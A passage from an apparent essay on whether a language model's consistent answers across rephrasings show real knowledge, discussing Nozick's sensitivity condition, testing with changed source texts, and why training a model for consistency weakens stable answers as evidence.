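The altered questions don't test sensitivity in Nozick's sense, because they change the question and not the facts. When a model answers from a supplied text, the tester can add a third group of prompts in which the text changes. The museum's model should give the same adult ticket price however a visitor phrases the question, a different price when she asks about children's tickets, and a new adult price when the one on the web page changes.

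### Whether it matters that the stability was trained in

A model drilled to say "Canberra" may still know the answer. A child learns that seven eights are 56 by repeating it until she no longer hesitates, and we still say she knows it. Safety depends on whether the method she uses now could easily give a wrong answer, and drill can make a method more reliable.

It matters where the answers used in training come from. Training on checked answers connects a model to the facts, much as a teacher does by teaching pupils from a good atlas. Training a model to repeat its own answer to a neutral prompt is more like having a pupil test herself from memory. She will become quicker and more confident, but if she began by thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she will go on saying so.

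Training a model to answer consistently also changes what a stable answer is evidence of. A model that gives the right answer under a hundred wordings without such training probably has the fact in a form it can use in many ways, but a model trained on similar wordings may just have learned which answer goes with them.

A teacher can tell the difference by asking how many days there are in eight weeks. Similarly, a tester can ask the model which city to visit to see Australia's parliament at work, as long as the developer did not train it on that question too. If the model answers such questions correctly, its drilling is no reason to deny that it knows the capital. A model that fails them may still know the capital, as a child may know her times tables before she can use them, but its hundred correct answers are then weaker evidence than they seemed.
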